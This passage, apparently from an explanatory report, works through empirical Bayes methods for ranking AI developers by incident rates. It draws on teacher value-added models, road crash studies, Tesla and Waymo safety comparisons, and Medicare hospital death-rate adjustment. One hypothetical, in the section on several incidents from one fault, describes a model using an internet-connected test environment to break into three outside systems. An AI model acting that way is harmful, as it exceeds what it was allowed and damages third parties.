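The estimate is a weighted average of the developer's own rate, $y/E$, and the group's average rate, $a/b$. The weight on the developer's own record is $E/(b+E)$, so it grows with exposure. The prior has the same effect as adding $a$ incidents and $b$ units of exposure to the developer's record. *Empirical Bayes estimates of observed event counts*, a manual page for the epidemiology software package epiR, gives the same formula for cases of disease.

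Take $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, and measure exposure in units of 10 million sessions:

| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.5 | 5 |
| Incidents | 0 | 5 |
| Raw rate | 0 | 1.00 |
| Weight on own record | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Shrunken estimate | 2 / 1.5 = 1.33 | 7 / 6 = 1.17 |

After both records are pulled toward the average, the developer with no incidents ranks second. It had only 5 million sessions, in which the average developer would expect just one incident. The other developer had five incidents in 50 million sessions, which is half the average rate over a much longer record.

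The small developer's estimate of 1.33 is also the lowest it could get with 5 million sessions, however careful it was. The large developer would have scored 0.33 with a clean record.

### Which average?

Pulling every developer toward the same average is unfair if their case mixes differ. Let $M$ be the number of incidents that an average developer would have recorded in the same place, which is $E \times h \times r$ in the main formula. If the developer effect $\theta$ has a gamma prior with mean 1, the estimate becomes

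$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{a+y}{a+M}$$

If every developer faces the same hazard, this gives the same ranking as before. An average developer would have had 1 incident in the small developer's place and 10 in the large one's, so the estimates are 2/3 = 0.67 and 7/12 = 0.58. If the small developer's users are instead three times as risky as average and the large one's are 25% less risky, the expected numbers become 3 and 7.5, and the estimates become 2/5 = 0.40 and 7/9.5 = 0.74. The small developer now ranks first because its clean record was harder to achieve with riskier users.

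Developers A and B from the first worked example each recorded 12 incidents. An average developer would have recorded 24 in A's place and 8 in B's. With $a = 2$, shrinkage moves A's $\theta$ from 0.5 to 0.54 and B's from 1.5 to 1.4. The changes are small because both records contain a fair number of incidents.

Highway engineers already estimate how dangerous roads are this way. In an example from *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026), a model predicts 4 crashes a year on a stretch of road, based on similar roads, but 12 happen. With $a = 5$, the road's own record gets a weight of 4/9, and the estimate is roughly 7.5 crashes a year. An engineer who relied on the 12 alone would probably credit the next repair with a drop in crashes that would have happened anyway.

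The paper fits a more elaborate model to 408,304 stretches of road in Ohio, and two of its findings bear on AI. The first is that crashes rose less than proportionally with traffic. Doubling the traffic on a road raised the expected number of crashes by 40% to 62%, depending on the type of road. If AI incidents also rise more slowly than use, a large developer will have fewer incidents per session without being any more careful, and the prediction $M$ should allow for that.

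The model also had to estimate missing traffic figures, because Ohio had measured traffic on only 31% of the stretches. It based each estimate on the road's features and its crashes, so a road with surprisingly many crashes got a higher traffic estimate. This works reasonably well when the model can learn how traffic and crashes are related from 128,021 measured roads. Few AI developers publish usage figures, so a similar model could wrongly attribute a product's bad record to a larger number of users.

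*Beyond Empirical Bayes* also keeps roads that had no crashes in 13 years, because leaving them out would make the average road look too dangerous. A public incident database has no entry for a developer without incidents. An analyst who calculates the average from the database alone will set it too high, and every developer in the database will look safer than it is.

### Several incidents from one fault

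The weight $E/(b+E)$ assumes that incidents are independent. The formulas for teachers show what happens when they aren't. In the simpler one that Bitler and colleagues describe, the weight on a teacher's own results is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}$$

where $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of teachers' true effects, $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of results among one teacher's pupils, and $n$ is the number of pupils. If $\sigma_u^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_e^2/n = 0.2$, the weight is 1/1.2 = 0.83.

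Some errors affect a whole class at once, like the mistakes in measuring height that made teachers seem to affect their pupils' growth. If such shocks have variance $\sigma_v^2$, the weight becomes

$$w = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}$$

With $\sigma_v^2 = 1$, the weight falls from 0.83 to 1/2.2 = 0.45. Adding pupils to the class barely raises it, because $n$ divides only the last term, and even a million pupils couldn't push it above 0.5. Adding years raises it more, because each year brings a new shock. Chetty and colleagues give a version for several years that divides both kinds of error by the number of years. Four years of classes would raise the weight to 1 / (1 + 1.2/4) = 0.77.

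The same applies to a faulty test environment. Suppose a contractor leaves one connected to the internet, and a model uses it to break into three outside systems. Each victim has suffered a separate incident, but all three incidents result from the developer's single failure to check the environment. Counting them as three failures exaggerates how much they reveal about the developer's practices. Running more tests in the same environment could add more incidents without adding much evidence.

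If every fault causes three incidents, the yearly count varies three times as much as a Poisson count with the same mean. The best weighted average then gives the developer's own record a weight of $E/(3b+E)$. Consider two developers with 20 million sessions each and the same prior as before:

| | If incidents are independent | If each fault causes three |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on own record | 0.67 | 0.40 |
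| Estimate with 6 incidents | 2.67 | 2.40 |
| Estimate with no incidents | 0.67 | 1.20 |

If each fault causes three incidents, the estimate changes more for the clean record than for the bad one. An average developer would then expect 1.3 faults in 20 million sessions instead of 4, so having none is much weaker evidence that a developer is safer than average.

However, counting only faults would go too far, because the number of incidents per fault partly reflects monitoring, which is one of the developer's own practices. One developer may notice a fault within an hour and have one incident, while another leaves the same fault in place for months and has ten. An analyst could estimate the number of faults and the number of incidents per fault separately if the developer publishes enough detail to group incidents by cause.

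### How quickly does an old record lose value?

Part of a teacher's effect seems to be permanent and part temporary. In elementary-school mathematics, Chetty and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between a teacher's results in adjacent years. The correlation fell to 0.25 for classes seven years apart, then stayed roughly stable at longer gaps. If a class did 0.20 standard deviations better than expected last year, the best prediction for this year's class is 0.43 × 0.20 = 0.086. If the good class was seven years ago, the prediction is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.050.

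Their method gives recent classes more weight. An earlier version of the study ignored this drift, and teachers' later results differed by less than its estimates had predicted.

AI developers probably change faster, since they can replace a model, a filter and half of a safety team within months. A simple correction is to discount old incidents and old exposure by the same factor. Suppose a developer had 10 incidents in 20 million sessions two years ago and 1 incident in 20 million sessions last year. With the same prior, counting both years equally gives (2 + 11) / (1 + 4) = 2.6 incidents per 10 million sessions, which is worse than the average of 2. Counting the older year at a quarter of its value gives (2 + 3.5) / (1 + 2.5) = 1.57, which is better than average.

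The discount applied to older records therefore determines the verdict, and nobody has measured the right discount for AI. Chetty and colleagues could estimate drift because they had data on thousands of teachers over many years. A handful of developers with two or three years of usable records can't provide a comparable estimate. A sensible analyst would choose the discount before looking at the records, because a developer with a bad past will argue for a steep one. Discounting also leaves less data, which pulls every developer's estimate closer to the average.

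### Ten developers cannot settle the prior

So far the values of $a$ and $b$ have been assumptions. In empirical Bayes, the analyst estimates them from the whole group's records. The usual procedure, described by Walters (2024) in *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics*, is to calculate the variance of the raw estimates and subtract the variance that chance alone would produce. The remainder is the estimated variance of the true effects.

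With thousands of teachers this works well, but with ten developers it doesn't. Suppose ten developers have 10 million sessions each, an average rate of 2 and a true variance of 2. Chance adds another 2 to the variance of their raw rates. Using a standard formula that Walters gives, the estimated variance has a standard error of

$$(2+2) \times \sqrt{2/10} \approx 1.8$$

A 95% interval for the true variance therefore runs from zero, which would mean all ten developers are equally safe, to about 5.5. With a thousand developers, the standard error would be about 0.18. The formula assumes bell-shaped distributions, but incident counts are skewed, which would make the interval for ten developers even wider.

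That range is wide enough to change the ranking in the main example. The three priors below all have an average rate of 2, but they differ in how much developers vary:

| Prior | Variance between developers | Small developer, 0 incidents | Large developer, 5 incidents | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 8$, $b = 4$ | 0.5 | 1.78 | 1.44 | Large |
| $a = 2$, $b = 1$ | 2 | 1.33 | 1.17 | Large |
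| $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ | 4 | 1.00 | 1.09 | Small |

The ranking changes when the variance between developers exceeds 3.2, which is well within the interval. If developers differ a lot, even a short clean record is fairly good evidence that a developer is one of the safe ones, but if they are all similar, a clean record is probably luck. We can't tell which is true from ten developers' records, so anyone who publishes a ranking should show it under several priors for the variance.

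A fully Bayesian model, like the one for Ohio's roads, averages over all the plausible values of the variance instead of relying on a single estimate, so its margins of error better reflect the uncertainty. But the analyst still has to say in advance which values are plausible, and with ten developers that choice will strongly affect the answer.

The shape of the prior matters too. In *A New Method for Estimating Teacher Value-Added*, Gilraine, Gu and McMillan (2020) estimated the shape from the data instead of assuming a standard one. They used both approaches to predict how much test scores would rise if schools dismissed the lowest-rated teachers. The predictions were similar in one data set, but in another the standard method substantially overestimated the gain. A gamma prior would poorly describe an industry with nine similar developers and one reckless one, and ten records would be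 too few to detect that shape reliably.

The problem is worse for severe incidents, because most developers have none. The epiR manual warns that its method performs poorly when the data contain many zeros. If none of the ten developers has had a severe incident, the data contain almost no information about how much the developers differ.

There is still a good general argument for shrinkage. Walters explains a theorem by the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein. If at least three estimates are unbiased, normally distributed and equally noisy, a suitable amount of shrinkage reduces their expected total squared error, whatever the true values are and even if the prior is wrong. But developers' estimates are not equally noisy, and the theorem applies only to the total error. Shrinkage can increase the error for a particular developer, which matters to a regulator deciding about that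 developer.

### Errors that shrinkage leaves in place or creates

Shrinking estimates toward the average reduces noise but does not remove bias from non-random sorting. *An Evaluation of Empirical Bayes's Estimation of Value-Added Teacher Performance Measures* (Guarino, Maxfield and colleagues, 2015) used simulated and real pupil data to test how well shrunken estimates rank teachers. The estimates performed well when schools assigned teachers to classes at random, and worse when they didn't. Under non-random assignment, the best methods adjusted explicitly for how pupils and teachers were matched. Shrinkage alone did not improve the rankings much.

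Shrinkage can hide some of the sorting bias in an AI developer's estimate at first, but the bias can then grow as exposure increases. Suppose a developer has an average safety record, with a true $\theta$ of 1, but its users are only half as risky as the analyst believes. The analyst expects 4 incidents and the developer has 2, so with $a = 2$ the estimate is 4/6 = 0.67. With ten times as much exposure, the analyst expects 40 incidents and the developer has 20. The estimate is now 22/42 = 0.52, which is further from the truth because the pull toward the average is weaker.

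Shrinkage can also hide a dangerous outlier. Walters points out that the bias it introduces is largest for the units furthest from the average. Suppose a new developer's true rate is 10 incidents per 10 million sessions, five times the average, and it has 5 incidents in its first 5 million sessions. Its raw rate matches the true rate of 10, but its shrunken estimate is (2 + 5) / (1 + 0.5) = 4.67. A regulator who saw only the shrunken estimate would underestimate the developer's incident rate by more than half.

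The regulator can do better by using the whole distribution instead of its mean. Given the same record, there is a 61% chance that this developer's rate is more than twice the average. Under a rule Walters describes, a regulator should act when such a chance exceeds $1/(1+c)$, where missing a bad performer is $c$ times as bad as wrongly acting against a good one. For a regulator who thinks that missing a dangerous developer is 19 times as bad as a needless investigation, the threshold is 5%.

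Ranking developers by estimated rate can favour newcomers, and the same rule corrects for this. A developer with no record gets the average rate, 2.0, so it ranks better than an established developer with 12 incidents in 50 million sessions, whose estimate is 14/6 = 2.33. But the newcomer has a 9% chance of a rate above twice the average, while the established developer's long record reduces that chance to 1%. With a threshold of 5%, the regulator would investigate only the newcomer.

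Giving newcomers the average is a bigger mistake if they are usually worse than average. Walters gives examples where quality and the amount of data go together. Teachers improve with experience, and weaker ones may leave the profession sooner, so the teachers with the most data tend to be better. Good hospitals also tend to attract more patients. (The next section describes a dispute over which average to use, centred on small hospitals.) If new AI developers averaged 3 incidents per 10 million sessions instead of 2, the estimate for the small developer with a clean record would be 3/1.5 = 2.0, not 1.33.

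Walters recommends checking for this problem by testing whether estimates rise or fall with their standard errors, and shows how to let the average depend on precision if they do. With ten developers, the test would detect only the strongest patterns. Evidence from outside the records, such as how newcomers monitor their models, would probably be more useful.

### Products and releases as units

An analyst can get more than ten units by treating each product or model release as a unit. Ten developers may have sixty releases between them, and the analyst can then measure how much releases from the same developer differ.

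The second teacher formula fits this case if $\sigma_v^2$ stands for differences between a developer's own releases. With the same numbers as before, one release gets a weight of 0.45 as evidence about its developer, and six releases get 1 / (1 + 1.2/6) = 0.83. Six good releases are therefore much better evidence of careful work than a single good release, even if the total exposure is the same.

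But the sixty releases come from only ten developers, too few to estimate precisely how much developers differ from each other. Releases from one company also share staff, code and test contractors, so if all six have the same flaw, they provide about as much evidence as one. Even if we knew a developer's average exactly, we wouldn't know how safe its next release will be, because in this example releases differ from their developer's average as much as developers differ from each other. Bosnjakovic found roughly the same pattern in models' behaviour in tests.

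Product-level estimates are useful to customers because they buy a particular product. A company-wide total can hide a coding agent's bad record if the company also runs a popular, mostly harmless chat service. An analyst could shrink each product's estimate toward the average for similar products, and adjust that average for the developer's other products. This would require incident reports that name the product and version, but even the developer is often unidentified in public databases.

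Walters also describes shrinkage for several outcomes at once. If schools that raise test scores also tend to raise graduation rates, a school's test scores can improve a noisy estimate of its effect on graduation. Similarly, data on a developer's common failures could improve the estimate of its severe ones. This helps only to the extent that the two are correlated across developers, and BP's injury rate at Texas City shows why we shouldn't assume they are.

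### How certain is a ranking?

In the main example, the large developer has a lower estimate than the small one (1.17 versus 1.33), but it is no more likely to be the safer of the two. The two gamma distributions give each developer a 50% chance of having the lower rate. The small developer's typical rate is lower, but it has a greater chance of a very high rate, which raises its average.

By contrast, the case-mix estimates of 0.54 and 1.40 give a 99% chance that Developer A is safer than Developer B. That figure unrealistically assumes that the analyst knows both companies' exposure, hazard and recording share exactly. If A's recording share were 0.2 instead of 0.6, A's expected number of recorded incidents would be 8, the same as B's, and the chance would fall to 50%.

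One solution is to give grades and allow ties. Walters explains a method that he and his colleagues used to grade large American employers on discrimination. In a simplified version for two developers, a ranking loses 1 point if the order is wrong and gains $g$ points if it is right, while a tie scores zero. Ranking one above the other then has a better expected score than a tie only if the chance that the order is right exceeds $1/(1+g)$. With $g = 0.25$, a wrong order is four times as bad as a right one is good, and the threshold is 80%. A and B would get different grades, while the small and large developers would tie.

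With more developers, comparing them in pairs can lead to contradictions. The evidence might separate the best from the worst, but neither from a third developer in the middle. The full method therefore chooses all the grades together. For ten AI developers, it might well produce only two or three grades, or just one if the records are short.

Wrong rankings don't always matter. Walters notes that they are most common when the true values are close together, in which case a customer who picks the wrong developer loses little. They matter more when a contract or a fine depends on which developer ranks first.

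Gelman and Price point out that reporting only the statistically significant differences from the average again favours large units, because even a small difference becomes significant in a large enough sample. They suggest drawing a plausible true value for every unit from its distribution, mapping those values, and repeating this several times. If the model is right, a unit's chance of being highlighted on any one map no longer depends on its sample size. For AI developers, an analyst could draw a set of plausible true rates a thousand times and report how often each company came first. The small and large developers would each come first in about half of the draws.

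## What did adjustment change for self-driving cars and hospitals?

Nobody has yet adjusted an AI developer's incident record for its circumstances, but researchers have made such adjustments for cars and hospitals. Adjustment removed most of Tesla's apparent safety advantage but left most of Waymo's. For small hospitals, the result depends heavily on which average the analyst moves their results toward.

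### Tesla's Autopilot had easier roads

Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road. In Tesla's quarterly reports from mid-2018 to early 2021, the crash rate per mile averaged 43% lower with Autopilot on than with only basic safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

Drivers mostly used Autopilot on fast roads, which have fewer crashes per mile. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) adjusted for this with two outside studies. In one, which followed 25 Teslas and a few other cars, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, compared with 30% of other miles. In the other, which recorded about 3,500 American drivers, crashes were 2.01 times as common per mile off freeways as on them.

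If a freeway mile has a hazard of 1, the average hazards are

$$\text{with Autopilot: } 0.93 \times 1 + 0.07 \times 2.01 = 1.07$$

$$\text{without Autopilot: } 0.30 \times 1 + 0.70 \times 2.01 = 1.71$$

Even if Autopilot made no difference to safety, the difference in roads would therefore give it 1.07 / 1.71 = 0.63 times the crash rate of driving without it. The actual ratio was 0.57, and 0.57 / 0.63 is about 0.90, so adjusting for roads reduces Autopilot's advantage from 43% to about 10%. In individual quarters, the adjusted figures ranged from 32% fewer crashes with Autopilot to 9% more.

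Goodall also adjusted for age. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, fewer than 1% were under 25, compared with 12% of American drivers. Drivers that young crash about twice as often as average. With the national mix of ages, Tesla's crash rates would have been about 11% higher. The adjustment matters for comparing Teslas with other cars, but not much for comparing Autopilot with the same owners' other driving.

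The 10% figure depends heavily on what counts as a crash. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deployed. Goodall took the factor of 2.01 from a broader group of crashes, which included those serious enough to report to the police, because that definition seemed closest to Tesla's. For airbag crashes alone, the same data show 29 per 100 million miles on freeways and 26 elsewhere. Those rates would make Autopilot's advantage 47% instead of 10%, but they are very imprecise because they are based on only about nine crashes. Goodall also cites an analysis by Brad Templeton that used death rates and also found that Autopilot's advantage narrowed substantially. Road type probably explains much of the 43%, but Tesla would have to publish its crashes by type of road to show how much.

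Drivers can also make Autopilot look safer by switching it off before difficult manoeuvres, such as leaving a freeway. Tesla partly corrects for this by attributing a crash to Autopilot if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact.

### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

Waymo runs taxis without a driver. Its safety web page updates a peer-reviewed comparison that covered 56.7 million miles when its staff published it in 2025. By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles, close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to drive without a death to match human drivers. Waymo reports these rates for crashes in which anyone was injured, whoever was at fault:

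| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The overall rate corresponds to about 182 injury crashes, compared with an expected 1,023. A Poisson calculation from these figures gives a 95% interval of 0.58 to 0.78 crashes per million miles, or a reduction of 79% to 85%. Waymo had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with a benchmark of 58, which is a reduction of 95% (interval roughly 85% to 99%).

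The reduction varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at human rates. It had 7 with pedestrians instead of 93, and 2 with no other vehicle or person involved instead of 72. The reduction was only 48% for front-to-rear crashes (88 instead of 169), in which other drivers can run into a Waymo car however well it drives.

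To calculate the benchmark, Waymo's researchers started with police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where its cars operate. They kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo uses, leaving out freeways. They then gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) found that this weighting raised the human crash rate by 10% to 47% in San Francisco and by 12% to 20% in the county that contains Phoenix, depending on the type of crash. Waymo's cars were mostly in the more dangerous parts of those cities, so a citywide comparison would have understated their safety relative to human drivers.

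Counting crashes consistently is hard. When two human drivers hit each other, the benchmark counts both cars. Counting that collision only once, while still dividing by everyone's mileage, would make a company's fleet look almost twice as dangerous by comparison. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police databases don't list untouched cars. This makes the comparison fair, but it omits any crash that a Waymo car caused without being touched.

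People also fail to report many crashes, but federal rules require Waymo to report even minor ones. Its researchers assume that police records miss 32% of human injury crashes, so they divide the recorded human rate by 0.68. In the report's formula, this corrects for a difference in the recording share $r$. The researchers don't make this correction for serious injuries or airbag crashes. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary between cities, and its margins of error don't include uncertainty about the 32%.

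### Do independent researchers agree?

Critics have complained that most of the evidence comes from Waymo. Gizmodo reports that company employees co-wrote much of the research, and that Waymo pointed in response to peer review and the raw data it makes available. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes Henry Liu, an expert who had seen no unbiased and transparent analysis. The article responds that Waymo's cars endanger people 80% to 90% less often than human drivers on a wide range of measures.

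The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by car insurers, has since made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' accounts of driverless crashes and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted a crash if an airbag deployed, for example, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% of 736 crashes from several companies met or might have met this standard.

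Of these crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), that rate was 68% lower than the human rate in the same places and years, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. IIHS compared Waymo crashes that a person should have reported with human crashes that people did report, which biases the comparison against Waymo. If people failed to report half of their crashes, Waymo's rate would be 84% lower instead of 68%.

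The IIHS study is not fully independent. It relies on Waymo's own mileage figures and on accounts the companies wrote, and two of its authors had worked with Waymo staff on *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), a set of recommendations for such studies. It is still good evidence because different researchers decided which crashes to count.

The two comparisons differ most in Austin, where IIHS found 4% more crashes than human drivers had and Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes. But the IIHS sample there was relatively small. The gap is harder to dismiss in San Francisco, where IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two comparisons count different things, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the smaller figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. Oddly, Waymo's human benchmark is 3.4 times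 as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but its own rate is only 1.2 times as high. Its cars may cope especially well with dense traffic, or police in the two cities may record injuries differently, but neither explanation would affect the other cities' results.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the kinds of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have, which doesn't require mileage data. In fairly severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the car in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The method assumes that how often a car gets hit reflects how much it drives, so driverless cars would look safer than they are if they braked abruptly and got hit more often as a result. But IIHS found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human-driven ones, which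 makes that explanation unlikely for Waymo.

### How much of Waymo's advantage is practice?

The benchmark accounts for where Waymo drives, at least down to parts of a city. If Waymo drove only in quiet neighbourhoods, the benchmark would fall, so the choice would not make the company look safer. In San Francisco the adjustment favours Waymo, but the effect is small. Even if it had raised the injury benchmark by the full 47%, removing it would lower the reduction only from 90% to 85%.

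Waymo did little freeway driving before November 2025, but this doesn't bias the comparison because the benchmark leaves out freeways too. Gizmodo also raises this as an objection, noting that about a quarter of human driving is on highways. City streets have about twice as many crashes per mile as freeways, by Goodall's figures, so the restriction gave Waymo harder driving. But the results don't show how safe its cars are on freeways.

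The benchmark doesn't account for when Waymo drives, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the comparison understates Waymo's safety if it does more of its driving at night than ordinary motorists do, and overstates it if it does less. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, used a new source of mileage data to build benchmarks for different hours and days. The comparison also leaves out snow, since the cities have little of it.

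Driverless crashes are also less likely to injure someone partly because the cars are often empty, which has nothing to do with how well they drive. A human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could be hurt, but Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody inside. In the crashes Jang compared, someone was injured in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had a passenger, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap.

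Rough calculations from these figures show how much Waymo's result depends on the two largest corrections:

| Assumption | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| No correction for unreported human crashes | 0.67 | 2.56 | −74% |
| Every Waymo car carries a passenger | 1.04 | 3.77 | −72% |
| Both changes | 1.04 | 2.56 | −59% |

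The passenger rows are based on the assumption that crashes in empty cars would have caused injuries as often as those in occupied cars if they had carried passengers, although the two kinds of trip may differ in route and speed. With both changes, timing could explain the remaining difference only if human drivers drove at times 2.5 times as dangerous as Waymo's, which seems unlikely. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, a measure that depends less on passengers.

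Most of the advantage therefore comes from Waymo's cars and how the company operates them. This includes the effect of choices within a neighbourhood, such as which route to take, because the benchmark doesn't adjust for individual streets. A car that turns left safely and one that avoids difficult left turns would get the same credit. Both behaviours count as the company's own practices, since another company could adopt them.

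People still disagree about which human drivers self-driving cars should be compared with. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo argues that this measures its effect on the status quo, and that nobody publishes the mileage needed for a benchmark of sober drivers or taxi drivers across many kinds of crash. City Journal criticises a report that compared Waymo with New York's professional drivers and reached an unfavourable conclusion from deaths and serious injuries alone. It argues that Waymo, all the city's drivers and its hired drivers were essentially tied on deaths, but the data were sparse. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* points out that companies, critics and regulators use different standards. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis should probably care about the drivers they would replace, who may be professionals. A large advantage over all drivers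 doesn't guarantee an equally large one over that group.

### How Medicare adjusts hospital death rates

Medicare publishes death rates for heart-attack patients at American hospitals. Comparing raw rates would penalise hospitals that treat sicker people, so its model predicts each patient's chance of dying from facts such as age and existing illnesses. A simplified version is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j + \beta X_{ij}$$

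where $p_{ij}$ is the chance that patient $i$ dies at hospital $j$, $X_{ij}$ describes the patient's condition, $\beta$ is how much those facts matter, and $\alpha_j$ is the hospital's effect. The model shrinks $\alpha_j$ toward the national average, and shrinks it more for hospitals with fewer patients. The published rate is then

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{predicted deaths at this hospital}}{\text{expected deaths at a typical hospital}} \times \text{national rate}$$

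Both predictions are for the same patients, so a hospital with very sick patients has a higher expected number of deaths as well.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the national death rate is 15%, and a small hospital treats 10 patients of ordinary risk, 3 of whom die, for a rate of 30%. If shrinkage gives the hospital's own rate a weight of 10% and the national rate a weight of 90%, the estimate is roughly 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 15% = 16.5%, which looks close to the national rate.

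### Are small hospitals average, or only assumed to be?

Hospitals that treat few patients typically have higher death rates, even after adjustment for patients' illnesses. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization* (George, Rosenbaum, Silber and colleagues, 2015) reports that research has found this fairly consistently. Some hospitals treat only a few heart attacks a year, while one in New York treats about two a day. Medicare's model shrinks small hospitals' estimated death rates toward the national average, which makes sense if small hospitals are as good as large ones on average. George and colleagues ask whether the resulting near-average rates are "a discovery or an assumption."

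In *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship* (2010), Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues tested Medicare's model on 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals and compared its results with those of an ordinary regression that adjusted for patients' illnesses. Medicare's model understated how much worse low-volume hospitals typically did, so the researchers recommended adding patient volume to it. The later study by George and colleagues covered 377,615 patients at 4,289 hospitals. It also found a mismatch between predicted and actual death rates, which was worst at the smallest hospitals, according to Chicago Booth's *How Health-Insurance Subsidies Can Help Patients and Hospitals*.

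In the invented example, suppose small hospitals have an average death rate of 20%. Pulling the hospital's 30% rate toward that average gives 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 20 = 21%, instead of 16.5%, even though the hospital's own record is the same.

Ash and colleagues objected to ratings that compare rural hospitals only with each other. Adding volume to the model can cause the same problem if it affects both the predicted and the expected rate. The expected rate would then be 20%, the rate for a typical small hospital, and the published rate would be 21 / 20 × 15 = 15.8%, so the hospital would again look almost average. Using volume only in the prediction, and a typical national hospital as the standard, avoids this. Silber and colleagues similarly warned that anyone who adds hospital characteristics to the model must report the results carefully.

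If the same small hospital had lost none of its 10 patients, its estimate would still be 0.9 × 20 = 18%, worse than the national average. That may be the best prediction for a patient choosing between hospitals, because 10 patients are too few to show much about the hospital. But it is an unfair judgment of the hospital's staff, because most of it comes from other hospitals' results. Medicare could publish volume-based predictions for patients and use a different standard for penalties. Silber later wrote that the model had not appreciably changed in a decade.

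### Checking hospital scores with ambulances

Patients' records can't show everything that makes one patient sicker than another, so a hospital may score well because its patients were healthier than their records suggested. Doyle, Graves and Gruber (2017), in *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality*, tested this using ambulance companies. Companies that serve the same area tend to prefer different hospitals. If chance largely determines which company answers a call, it also partly determines which hospital the patient goes to.

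In an invented example, one ambulance company takes 70% of its patients to a high-scoring hospital and 30% to a low-scoring one, and another company does the reverse. If the first company's patients have a death rate one percentage point lower, the difference between the hospitals' death rates is 1 / (0.7 − 0.3) = 2.5 points. We divide by 0.4 because the choice of company changes the hospital for only 40% of patients.

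Doyle and colleagues found that higher-scoring hospitals did produce better results. A two-standard-deviation improvement in a composite score built from data Medicare collects reduced deaths and readmissions by about 15%. The method assumes that ambulance companies don't differ in other ways that affect survival, such as the skill of their crews, and it applies to patients whose hospital depends on which company picks them up.

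This is good evidence that the scores contain information about care. It is weaker support for the death-rate model, because the composite combines several measures. The composite also isn't a prediction of deaths, so the 15% can't be converted into a forecast bias like the 2.6% that Chetty and colleagues found for teachers. Scores can identify better hospitals on average and still be badly wrong about a particular small hospital.

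### What AI developers lack

Hospitals can count deaths, which are easy to define. A hospital that scans fewer patients finds fewer blood clots, but it can't overlook deaths in the same way. Carmakers and regulators have had more trouble defining an outcome. Tesla changed its reporting categories. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) describes how the company also revised earlier reports, partly because it had counted some crashes twice.

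Driverless-car companies must report crashes under a federal order, but a tow in that data doesn't always mean the crash was severe. Jang found 791 crashes in which a tow truck took away only the driverless car, and 159 in which one took away the other vehicle. Companies send tow trucks for cars that can't restart their automation, even if the damage is slight. Counting every tow as a sign of a severe crash made reversing crashes look 10 times as common among driverless cars as among human-driven ones. Without those tows, the excess disappeared.

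The companies also write the descriptions. Jang used a language model to identify which vehicle struck the other. The reported contact points showed that the driverless car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model recognised only 7 of them. Language models could have the same problem classifying AI developers' incident reports. Having people read every report is more reliable, but Teoh and colleagues call that unsustainable as the number of crashes grows.

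No equivalent of the federal crash order covers all of AI developers' incidents, and there is no agreed unit for measuring their exposure. Driverless cars have a good unit, mileage, but companies don't have to publish it. IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox but couldn't calculate a crash rate for either. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that there is no common standard for judging safety claims because the data are inconsistent. The best evidence from driving therefore compares one company with humans. It can't rank the companies against each other, and estimating θ for AI developers would require that kind of comparison.

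IIHS had about 222 billion miles of human driving as a benchmark, so nearly all the statistical uncertainty came from Waymo's 64 crashes. An AI developer's benchmark would come from a few other developers, whose records are also short and incomplete. Silber and colleagues could find a relationship between volume and deaths because they had 3,629 hospitals, but a dozen AI developers are too few to find a similar relationship.

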